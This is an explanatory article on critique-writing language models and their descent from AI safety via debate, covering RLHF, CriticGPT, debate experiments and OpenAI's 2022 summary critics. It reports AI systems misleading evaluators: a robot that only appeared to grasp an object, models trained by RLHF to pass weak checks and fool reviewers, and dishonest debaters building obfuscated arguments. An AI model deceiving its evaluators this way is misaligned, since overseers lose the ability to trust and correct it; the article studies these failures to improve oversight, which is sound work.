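# Critique-writing language models and their descent from AI safety via debate

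## Why a human judge may need a second model

A critique-writing language model, or critic, reads another model's answer and writes critiques, each describing a specific flaw. The critiques should help a judge, the person or model that gives the final verdict on the answer, notice things the judge would otherwise miss. At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) built critics for summaries of short texts in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built CriticGPT, a critic for computer code, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*.

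Both groups consider their work part of scalable oversight, the study of methods that help judges assess outputs they couldn't assess alone. The idea that one model should attack another's answer predates both systems and appears in a 2018 proposal called debate, a game in which two models take turns arguing and a judge picks the winner.

### How ratings become a training signal

The case for critics starts with how companies train chat assistants. A language model first learns to continue text from the internet, and developers then show it example answers until it follows instructions. Next, they use people's judgments of its answers to train it further, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula. It also depends on people finding it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good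 one, as Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The rest of this explanation uses one example, a programming task that asks for a Python function that takes a file path and opens the file only if it is inside a directory named "/safedir". Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) wrote the task for a security study, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, and McAleese and colleagues reused it to illustrate what a critic does.

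Developers begin by sampling several functions from the model for the same task. The functions differ because the model picks each word partly at random. Suppose one checks whether the path starts with the text "/safedir", while another compares the path folder by folder. A human rater then marks the better of the two.

Many such choices then go into a reward model, usually a modified copy of the language model that gives any answer a single number, r. Developers fit it so that the gap between two numbers predicts the rater's choice. In the common Bradley–Terry form,

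P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards predict a coin toss, and a gap of 2 predicts that A wins about 88% of the time.

From this point the reward model takes the place of the raters. The language model (in this role, the "policy") writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy to produce answers that score higher. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, because the reward model is only a proxy and heavy optimisation favours answers that it mistakenly scores highly.

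A reward model is also useful without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the language model produces N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Both procedures favour answers that the reward model predicts raters will like, and neither checks whether the function is safe.

### An answer that survives inspection

ChatGPT's function for the task appears in OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024). With shorter variable names, the check comes to this:

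```python
full = os.path.abspath(path)
safe = os.path.abspath("/safedir")
if not full.startswith(safe):
    raise FileAccessError(...)
```

The call to abspath turns the path into a full address and resolves any "..", which means "go up one folder". A rater who knows a little about security will probably try "/safedir/../etc/passwd", the classic way to climb out of a directory. abspath reduces this to "/etc/passwd", which does not begin with "/safedir", so the function rejects it. An ordinary file such as "/safedir/notes.txt" opens as it should, so the function passes both of these sensible tests.

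The function should refuse to open "/safedir_old/salaries.txt", because the folder "/safedir_old" is beside "/safedir", not inside it. But startswith compares characters, not folders, and the first eight characters match, so the file opens. Someone can also place a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) inside "/safedir". Since abspath does not follow links, the function will open whatever the link points to.

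People do miss this sort of thing. Perry and colleagues gave the task to 47 participants, of whom 33 could use an AI assistant. Four people in each group wrote a secure solution, which was 12% of the assisted group and 29% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for experience and security training, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself. The way the failures happened is more informative. The assistant's code frequently checked only that the path began with "/safedir". One participant asked it to add the directory restriction, got a function with exactly that check, and submitted it. The assisted participants were also more confident, on average, that their answers were secure.

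A rater who misses the sibling folder may well prefer the startswith version, because it is short and easy to read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model writes that version in 60% of its attempts and a safe one in 40%, and that a reward model trained on such raters' judgments scores every startswith version slightly above every safe one. Best-of-4 sampling then returns a safe function only when all four attempts are safe, which happens 0.4⁴ of the time, or about 3%. Even a slight preference therefore raises the share of flawed answers from 60% to 97%. If the raters had caught the flaw and the reward model had learned the opposite preference, the flawed share would have dropped to 0.6⁴, or about 13%.

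Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general result. Let g be 1 for a flawed answer and 0 for a sound one, and let U be the share of the model's ordinary answers that score no higher than the answer in question. Best-of-N sampling changes the rate of flawed answers by exactly

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

In the invented case the change is 0.37, from 60% to 97%. It is positive whenever flawed answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones. Training behaves in much the same way. In the ideal case it multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the developers optimise. The paper is about sycophancy, a model's agreement with a user's false belief, but the theorem holds for any trait of an answer. The paper also points out that optimisation can only enlarge a bias already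 in the learned reward, and in RLHF that reward comes from the raters.

An early case of human evaluators being misled dates from the start of modern training on human feedback. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), written with DeepMind's safety team, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead held its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth. A critic is an attempt to help evaluators see more in text and code in the same way.

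It is less settled whether language models drift towards convincing errors under ordinary training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, giving student evaluators ten minutes to check each program a model wrote. In a pilot, evaluators had written only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers simulated their judgement by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. After the model was trained, the share of its programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although correctness barely changed, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

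Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the study's code. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the training setup for the study's other half, on reading comprehension, cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered, and that the reward model never received the story. When they fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the programming half, they found that roughly a third of the task descriptions were missing their endings, but they did not rerun that training or the human evaluation. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the study measured how strong it is. That seems right, because the programming figures show what can happen when passing two easy tests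 is enough to earn the reward, as the "/safedir" function would, but give little indication of how large the effect would be in a commercial system.

Developers can now avoid using human raters where a program can check the answer, as with many mathematics and coding problems. They reward the model for passing the check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the "/safedir" example, this only moves the difficulty to writing the tests, because somebody still has to think of the sibling folder. As a model improves, its remaining mistakes also get subtler and raters find its answers harder to compare, which is the reason OpenAI gave for building CriticGPT.

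### Finding a flaw and confirming one

In its critique of the function, CriticGPT flagged the check on the line with `startswith` as insecure because users "could exploit this with symlinks or by naming directories similarly." It recommended using `os.path.commonpath` or a more robust method instead.

A rater who has read this critique can test it by creating a folder named "/safedir_old", putting a file in it, and passing the file's path to the function. If the file opens, the critique is right.

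Without the critique, the same rater has to look for a flaw that could lie in the handling of links, in an odd input, or in the behaviour of a library the rater has never used. There may be no flaw at all, and the rater has no way to tell when to stop looking. With the critique, the rater only has to check one input and one result. A single file that opens when it should not is enough to confirm the flaw, although no number of passed tests would prove the function safe. RLHF already assumes that judging an answer is easier than writing it. AI assistance adds the assumption that judging the help must be simpler than judging the original answer. Saunders and colleagues treat this as the key assumption, and their example is that verifying a bug is easier than finding one.

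A critique is not always easy to check. McAleese and colleagues mention bugs that spread over many lines and cannot be explained briefly, and claims too obscure for a rater to check. Even the "/safedir" critique needs careful checking. The call it recommends, commonpath, compares two paths folder by folder and returns the part they share, which fixes the sibling-folder problem. But commonpath does not follow symbolic links, which require another call, such as os.path.realpath. A rater who confirmed the sibling-folder problem but did not check the recommended call could approve a repaired function that still mishandled symbolic links.

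### True claims, complete lists and the missing reply

Critics can miss flaws or invent them, and researchers measure the two failures separately. Precision is the share of a critic's claims that are true, and recall is the share of the real flaws that it reports. For example, a critic might claim that the function lets through a sibling folder, a symbolic link, and a path with "..". The third claim is a hallucinated bug, meaning a flaw that does not exist, because abspath removes the ".." before the comparison. If the first two are the only real flaws, the critic has perfect recall and a precision of two thirds. A more cautious critic that mentioned only the sibling folder would have perfect precision and a recall of one half.

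McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also contained more invented problems and more nitpicks (true but unimportant complaints). Many raters would call it a nitpick, for example, to point out that the function raises a FileAccessError, which is not built into Python. If no other line defines it, a refused path produces the wrong error message, but the file still isn't opened. The best balance depends on the judge. A judge who keeps checking is no worse off if the critic overlooks a flaw, but an invented flaw can make the judge mark down a sound answer unless someone points out that the claim is false.

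One sentence about abspath is enough to rebut the claim about "..". In a debate, the model defending the answer would have the next turn and be rewarded for a good rebuttal. In CriticGPT's setup, the critic writes once and no model replies, so the rater has to come up with any rebuttal alone. McAleese and colleagues concede that a single step of critique may be substantially weaker than a procedure with several steps, such as debate.

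## Debate as a safety proposal and its first tests, 2018 to early 2022

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two models see a question and each state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge might follow an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

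The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises Alice's chance of winning lowers Bob's by the same amount. Bob therefore gains nothing by letting one of her false statements pass. Irving and colleagues considered but rejected rewarding both models whenever both seemed honest, because nobody has a definition of honesty to start from and the models could earn the reward by agreeing on a consistent set of lies.

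Training would use self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did to master Go and chess. As one side improves, the other faces a harder opponent. Because human time is limited, a reward model that predicts the human judge's verdict would decide most of the debates. After training, developers could use the opening answers without running the rest of the debate, because a model that loses whenever it lies should have learned to answer truthfully from the start.

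The proposal depends on what "AI safety via debate" calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The authors say that only experiments can settle whether this holds for a given kind of question and judge. If it does, they hope that training will end in an equilibrium, a state in which neither model can do better by changing its strategy alone, and that both models will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also worry that training might go in circles. Both models could become honest and lose the skill of pointing out lies because they no longer meet any. One could then go back to lying and win for a while.

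### Answers, flaws and flaws of flaws

The introduction to "AI safety via debate" presents the critic as a step towards debate. For some tasks, a person can show the model what to do. Other tasks are too hard for a person to perform, but the person can still recognise a good result. For even harder tasks, the answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so Irving and colleagues imagine a "system trained to both give answers and point out flaws in answers". This fairly describes what OpenAI built for summaries four years later. But the person may also be unable to judge the alleged flaw, which may have flaws of its own that need pointing out, and so may those. Debate continues this process until the judge can decide.

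"AI safety via debate" made this precise with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. In the analogy, a program H takes the place of the human judge. H runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, and it outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models can be arbitrarily powerful, and the only limit is what H can check. In the formulas below, q is the question, ∃x means "there is an x" and ∀y means "for every y".

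| What happens | Formula | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| The judge answers alone and the model imitates the judge | H(q) | P |
| The model gives an answer x and the judge evaluates it | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| The model gives an answer x, a critic alleges a flaw y, and the judge decides | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Two models alternate for a number of steps that can grow with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

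A typical NP problem is to find a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once. Finding one can take an extremely long time, but anybody can check a proposed trip quickly. RLHF also relies on answers being easier to check than to find.

The third row describes two-step debate, the shortest kind, with one answer and one critique. Its formula is true when there is an answer x that the judge accepts whatever flaw y the critic alleges. In the "/safedir" task, x is the function, y is a file path, and H runs the function on that path and outputs 0 if the function opens a file outside the directory. The version with startswith fails because the path "/safedir_old/salaries.txt" makes H output 0. A safe version passes because no such path exists. Nobody could try every path, but nobody needs to if the critic always picks a damaging path when one exists.

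That "always" is the first of two strong assumptions. The symbol ∀y covers every possible objection, so the formula describes a critic that finds a flaw whenever one exists. If a real critic overlooks the sibling folder, the judge accepts the startswith version and the formula no longer applies. The second assumption is that the judge assesses each alleged flaw correctly. This is easy when H can run the code, but a human judge may believe a hallucinated bug and reject a sound answer. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Saunders and colleagues used the same hierarchy in 2022 to describe their own critics.

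PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The paper proves that for any problem in this class, optimal debate with a suitable polynomial-time judge finds the right answer. Its example of counting primes shows how a weak judge can manage this. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below one million. The judge cannot check the total, but Alice also has to say how many of these primes are in the lower half of the range, which determines the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. A critic with one turn could say that the total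 or the count for the lower half was wrong, but that would hardly help the judge.

### What a reply adds

In the paper's best-known example, Alice and Bob debate the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. If the judge can rank any two destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one, because Bob can beat every opening answer except the best. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look better. Bob then points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

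Each statement reverses the verdict, and the judge could have felt sure after any of them. *AI safety via debate* therefore proposes ending a debate when one side resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide. A two-step debate would have stopped at Bali, which is the right choice only because expedited passports are available. Without them, the judge would have picked an impossible trip, and Alice would have had no turn to say so. Alice's reply serves the same purpose as the sentence about abspath that refutes the false claim about "..".

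The example also shows why debates can be short. Alice and Bob follow one line of argument instead of listing everything that matters about beaches, temperatures and prices, and a debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice had answered "Bali" by switching to Hawaii, she would have conceded that Alaska was a bad answer. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points. This is enough to pick a winner, but a programmer repairing a function usually needs the whole list of bugs, so a critic that stopped at the first decisive flaw would win debates and still be a poor reviewer. Irving and colleagues also saw a problem with conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence, since a single line of argument reaches only one of them. They suggested that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other attack any part of the summary, but were not sure that this would work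 in general.

### Pixels in place of arguments

In 2018 language models could not yet hold a debate, so the paper's only full experiment used pixels in place of statements. The images came from MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to name a digit from only six non-black pixels. When those pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels instead of six, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

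The comparison was reasonably hard on the honest player, because the researchers tried all nine wrong digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them fooled the judge. But the liar had to name the false digit before either player revealed a pixel. When the researchers let the liar change digits during the game, accuracy with six pixels was 74.4%.

The experiment tested only part of debate. A player could choose a misleading pixel but could not show a false one, so the judge never had to tell a true statement from a lie. Instead of trained players, the experiment used a search program that chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations against the same judge it had to convince. The result is evidence that competition can select useful information for a weak judge, which is one part of what a critic does. The experiment did not test whether a judge can recognise a false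 critique, or whether training produces a critic that finds real flaws.

A website that the researchers built for human players came closer to testing that. The players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, argued about it in ordinary language, and could each reveal a single pixel to a judge who could not see the picture. Suppose Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and Bob says the green is a blade of grass. Alice can reply that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and they can keep narrowing the dispute until they disagree about one pixel. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in these games, but they had only played informally.

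Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the pixel game into a general mathematical model. Each debater reveals up to N facts about the world, and the judge updates perfectly on every fact. If the right answer depends on no more than N facts, truth wins, because the honest debater can reveal all of them without help. With fewer turns, the judge may not learn the truth, even if nobody lies and the judge makes no mistakes. For example, the question might be whether an even number of four switches are on, with each debater allowed to reveal three facts. If the honest debater reveals three switches and the other debater reveals something irrelevant, the judge is still at 50–50, because the answer depends on the fourth switch.

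### Amplification and recursive reward modeling

Two proposals from the same year are closely related to debate, and critique-writing models can be traced to either. Irving and colleagues report that they found debate while trying to understand amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) set out in full a few months later in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. In the amplification step, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of a model, and combines the replies into an answer. The person and the copies together should do better than a single copy. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, and the person repeats the process with the improved copies, a procedure called iterated amplification.

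For the "/safedir" function, the person might ask one copy whether the code resolves "..", another whether it compares whole folders, and another whether it follows symbolic links. Together the replies would amount to a critique. But the copies have no stake in the outcome, while a debater answers every question in defence of one conclusion. The person also has to think to ask about folders. In debate, finding the damaging question is the opponent's job, and the opponent can find one that no human would have thought of. Irving and colleagues saw this as an advantage of debate, but added that amplification would gain it too if the questioner were trained as an adversary.

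Christiano and colleagues tested their method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as fast as it did when trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program split the problems, so the experiments could not show whether people can divide real problems this way, as the authors say.

Recursive reward modeling applies a similar idea to evaluation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes training one agent with RLHF, then having it help a person evaluate a second agent whose work is too hard for the person to evaluate alone. The resulting feedback trains the second agent, which can then help with a third. In one example, an agent writes a novel, and assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. In another, an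 agent writes a research paper and an assistant reviews the experiments, effectively acting as a critic. The proposal also has one agent list the aspects on which to evaluate a piece of work, and another criticise the list for what it leaves out.

For this to work, helping with an evaluation has to be easier than producing the work. Leike and colleagues also borrowed the formula ∃x ∀y from Irving and colleagues, with x as one agent's behaviour and y as the other agent's assistance. But a debater is rewarded for winning, while an assistant is rewarded when the person judges its assistance to be good. An assistant can therefore do well by truthfully reporting that it found nothing wrong, and no opponent has to reply to it. A critic that people rate for the quality of its critiques is more like this assistant than like Bob.

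Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would accumulate, so that a slightly bad assistant leads to a worse agent, which then becomes the next assistant. They hoped that training agents to look for each other's mistakes might keep the errors small.

### Tests with human debaters

Because nobody had models that could argue well, researchers used people to test whether argument helps a judge who knows less than the debaters. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 over short, tricky physics questions, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. An honest expert defended the right answer and a dishonest one a wrong answer. The aim was for judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Free-text debates did not work reliably, even when capable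 judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or reinterpreted an earlier statement when it was attacked.

The team responded with stricter rules. Debaters had to pick one disputed claim and spend the next round on it. They could also cross-examine a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which did not know how the argument had developed since. This is simple with a language model. With people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in practice. A critic that writes only once has no chance to dodge, but its judge also cannot ask what a vague critique means.

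In January 2020, the research organisation Ought published an experiment in which no judge saw the whole argument (Ought, 2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. One weak step was enough to reject the claim. Judges who saw only the claims did no better than chance. The full method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly. Of the 11 claims it accepted, 10 were true, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. The researchers chose the settings for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data. Accuracy fell to 59% and 55% with two other settings they reported, so the 69% probably overstates the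 method's accuracy.

With one of those other settings, the method accepted nine false claims. In eight cases, the judges had not noticed that necessary evidence was missing. The second expert often could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations and no sentence in a review states what the argument for a claim leaves out. In one case, the claim that a film's activists were in high school was supported by quotations calling them "kids" and "brats". The review showed that they were older, but only through details scattered across the text. Ought concluded that rebuttals should be able to include explanations as well as quotations, which a written critique can do. William Saunders, the first researcher Ought listed, later became first author on OpenAI's 2022 study of models that critique summaries.

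The physics debates had run into a problem that the new rules did not solve. A dishonest debater could often produce an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could say where. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* (late 2020). Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is a product of smaller primes, though nobody has found them. A dishonest debater claims that no such primes exist, then splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one half is false, but would have to factor the number to keep identifying a false half as the ranges shrink. The debate about counting primes used the same halving, and it worked only because Bob could count the primes in each half.

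Barnes and Christiano did not expect this argument to work in a real debate, since the honest debater might explain to the judge that factoring is hard. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a related claim that would be true about half the time if the answer were wrong, argues for that claim, and argues that the answer follows from it. The debater then supports each of these two parts in the same way. In a version using only formal logic, exactly one of two statements is false after the first split, one of four after the second, and one of 1,024 after the tenth. A judge who inspects any one statement will then almost certainly find it correct. The honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater can also say about a long, correct argument.

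The two researchers could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They gave no success rates and had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so it is hard to say how often the trick would work elsewhere. It is a problem for the theory however often it works. The PSPACE result needs debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters also have to work in polynomial time, the judge can only trust answers in a much more limited class called MA, roughly those whose full justification is short enough to write down and check. The same problem arises with a single critic, because a rater who approves an answer when the critic finds nothing is following the rule used in the OpenAI debates, where an argument stood if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

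*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) reported a larger test in April 2022, shortly before OpenAI published its work on summaries. Fourteen freelance writers read stories of about 5,000 words and argued for a right or a wrong answer to questions about them, using at most 500 characters plus a few quotations. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds and could see the whole story. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments for both answers did not improve on the quotations, and judges who said they had read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they had ignored them.

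Judges had only 90 seconds to weigh two arguments against a long story, although pilot runs with 60 and 120 seconds gave similar results. A more important limit was that the writers worked independently, so neither argument pointed out the other's weaknesses. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need counterarguments to be useful, and they tested this later the same year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022). That study added a second round in which the writers answered each other, but judges were still about as accurate with the arguments as without them. The lack of replies therefore cannot fully explain why the arguments did not help. The debaters' limited skill may be part of the reason, since judges did benefit from later debates between experienced human debaters, according to *Empirical Progress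 on Debate*, and between language models, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

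## Models that criticise their own summaries, 2022

By 2022, language models could write passable comments on an ordinary text, so researchers no longer needed people to play the critic. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), by William Saunders and colleagues, credits amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling for the idea of using AI to help human evaluators. Saunders had built the web interface for the debates that Barnes and Christiano ran after Ought's film-review experiment, and the 2022 paper lists him as a co-author of that work. Jan Leike, also on the 2022 team, was first author of the recursive reward modeling proposal. The paper calls AI assistance for evaluators "an important pillar of our alignment strategy". OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* likewise names recursive reward modeling and debate among the techniques that the company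 wanted to use.

The main experiment of 2022 was closer to recursive reward modeling than to two-step debate, because people judged the summary and not only the critique. A person could reject every critique and still fault the summary for another reason. No model rebutted the critiques, and the critic received no reward for winning.

The study kept debate's account of why critiques should help. Saunders and colleagues use the complexity hierarchy of Irving and colleagues to argue that critiques are the natural form of help, and that at the next level up another model would criticise the critiques. They did not implement that step.

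### Six tasks for one model

Topic-based summarisation means summarising what a text says about one subject. In one of the paper's examples, a narrator describes a quiet king who does every job himself, and the last words reveal that he is Steve, a character in the video game Minecraft. The question is about the story's setting. This example can illustrate all six of the main tasks the model learned.

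| Task | What the model sees besides the text and question | What it writes | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base task | Nothing else | An answer | The story takes place in a medieval kingdom |
| Critiqueability | An answer | Whether the answer contains a flaw | Yes |
| Critique | An answer | One specific flaw | The answer should say that the setting is a video game |
| Helpfulness | An answer and a critique | Whether the critique points out a real shortcoming | Yes |
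| Conditional refinement | An answer and a critique | A new answer that deals with the critique | A medieval kingdom in Minecraft |
| Direct refinement | An answer | A better answer, without the aid of a critique | A medieval kingdom, in a video game |

Most of these tasks take a model's output as their input, so the team collected data in three rounds. In the first, labelers (contractors OpenAI paid by the hour) read short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, then wrote and answered one to eight questions about each text. Usually one question was about something the text did not mention, so its correct answer was blank.

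A model trained on these answers then wrote summaries for the second round. Labelers criticised these summaries and wrote improved versions. Each critique had to be specific and cover a single problem. An answer with no critiques counted as flawless, and labelers had to write at least one critique to rate an answer below the top score of 7. In the third round, the latest model wrote 8 to 16 critiques of an answer and labelers marked the helpful ones. After each round, the team trained a new model on all the data collected so far. The final training set for topic-based summaries had about 6,200 human answers, 15,300 critiques and 41,700 judgements of whether a critique was helpful.

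All of this training was supervised fine-tuning, so the model learned to reproduce what the labelers had written. The researchers did not use reinforcement learning, and they say the critic was therefore unlikely to write anything that no labeler would have written. This is a large departure from debate, which rewards a debater for any objection that wins, even one that no person would have thought of.

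The same model wrote both the summaries and the critiques, so neither role had an advantage in ability. Saunders and colleagues expected the critic to "know about" any mistake that the summariser knew about. Self-play in debate matches the two sides in the same way. Using one model for both roles doesn't help with mistakes that the model cannot recognise in either role. A model that misunderstood a story when summarising it may well misunderstand it again when looking for errors.

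The critic also had no way to say that a summary was fine. Its input asked whether there were any critiques and already contained the answer "Yes", so it wrote one even for a perfect summary. To decide whether a critique was worth reading, the team used the model's own estimate of its helpfulness:

helpfulness score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

P(Yes) and P(No) are the probabilities the model gives to answering "Yes" and "No" when asked whether the critique is helpful. The critiqueability score applies the same formula to whether the answer has a flaw. In one of the paper's random samples, a summary used "principals" where it meant "principles". The critic's correct suggestion scored 0.73 for helpfulness, while its suggestion to add an "l" scored 0.13. But the score was far from reliable. For a summary about a historian's family, the model gave 0.83 to a complaint about a missing detail that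 the labeler rejected.

### Eight critiques beside each summary

In the main experiment, labelers wrote as many different critiques of a summary as they could. Half of them worked alone. The others saw up to eight critiques from the best model, ranked by helpfulness score, with the scores shown. They could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and then edit it.

The model wrote some of the summaries, labelers wrote others honestly, and the same labelers also wrote deliberately misleading ones. Three kinds of summary and two conditions made six combinations for each question. Six labelers, none of whom had seen the text before, each took one combination. The texts were longer than those in the training data, because the researchers expected help to make a bigger difference on longer texts. Labelers had no time limit. They were told to read only as much of the text as they needed,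 but to take long enough to find all possible critiques at least 90% of the time.

Labelers with help from the model found about 50% more critiques, and they found more for all three kinds of summary. Most of their critiques came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of those they copied. With help, labelers found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

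Help did not noticeably change how long the work took, apart from about a minute for each additional critique. An earlier trial with four or eight critiques gives a sense of the scale:

| Critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Critiques found per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 |
| Four | 5.82 | 1.06 |
| Eight | 6.26 | 1.31 |

The team also tried highlighting quotations that supported each critique. This saved labelers a little under a minute but did not help them find more flaws. Highlighting the words shared by the critique and the text saved almost as much time.

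Most of the additional critiques were about minor flaws, and the most common complaint was that a summary had left something out. Critiques of major and critical flaws and of factual errors also increased, but by less. One of the paper's random samples shows how a small complaint can affect a rating. A labeler without help gave 7 out of 7 to the model's summary for a question about the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury. A labeler with help gave it 5, criticising only its failure to say that the Treasury was the government's finance department. The critic had written that complaint but given it a helpfulness score of only 0.17.

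### Planted flaws

Labelers who listed more criticisms and gave lower ratings may have been noticing more real flaws, or the critiques may have misled them into faulting sound summaries. Saunders and colleagues could not distinguish these possibilities from the labelers' verdicts, because a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like an accurate critique of a poor one.

The labelers who wrote the deliberately misleading summaries had to include a serious flaw that a reader would take a long time to notice, and to write down a critique that exposed it. They later checked whether other labelers had found the flaw, and judged whether each of those labelers' other critiques was valid.

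| Results for misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers found the planted flaw | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Valid and novel critiques per summary | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The ranges are one standard error on each side. If the two groups are independent, the 18-point gain in planted flaws is about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The paper describes this gain as 50%, although the two rates imply about two thirds. The gain in novel critiques is less than one standard error and could easily be noise.

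A summary of the duties of Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs shows how critiques could help labelers. The writer had changed a few words so that the ministry seemed to deal with offences by judges. A labeler without help missed this and complained about two omissions instead. The model's critique stated that the ministry was not responsible for preventing offences by judges and ministry staff, and the labeler who saw this critique used it. In another sample, the writer had added a claim that the film-maker Andrew Birkin moved into a silver bus. The model's critique mentioned the bus, while the unassisted labeler wrote only that the summary misconstrued some details, which would be little use to anyone trying to correct it.

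Critiques could also lead a labeler to the wrong point. One misleading summary of the Treasury's work listed only a few responsibilities without indicating that there were almost 50. The assisted labeler missed this and instead adopted a complaint about the Customs and Excise Division that the model itself had scored at 0.04.

The nearly constant share of valid critiques is good evidence that help from the model did not make labelers much more gullible. But the total number of critiques rose, so the number of invalid ones must have risen too, by these figures from about 0.23 per summary without help to 0.39 with it. Whether the extra valid critiques are worth the extra invalid ones depends on whether anyone checks them before the ratings become training data. Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

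In a commentary also titled *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a former colleague of the OpenAI team considered this the study's cleanest test and suggested that natural errors in the model's summaries would probably give the same result, though they are much harder to measure. That is plausible, but the test cannot confirm it, because people wrote the misleading summaries and the critic was looking for mistakes it had not made. When a model criticises its own summary, the confusion that caused an error may also prevent the model from finding it.

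### Larger models and harder answers

A more capable model should be a better critic, but its own answers should also have fewer and subtler flaws for it to find. If its answers improve faster than its criticism, its critiques will become less useful just as people start to need them more.

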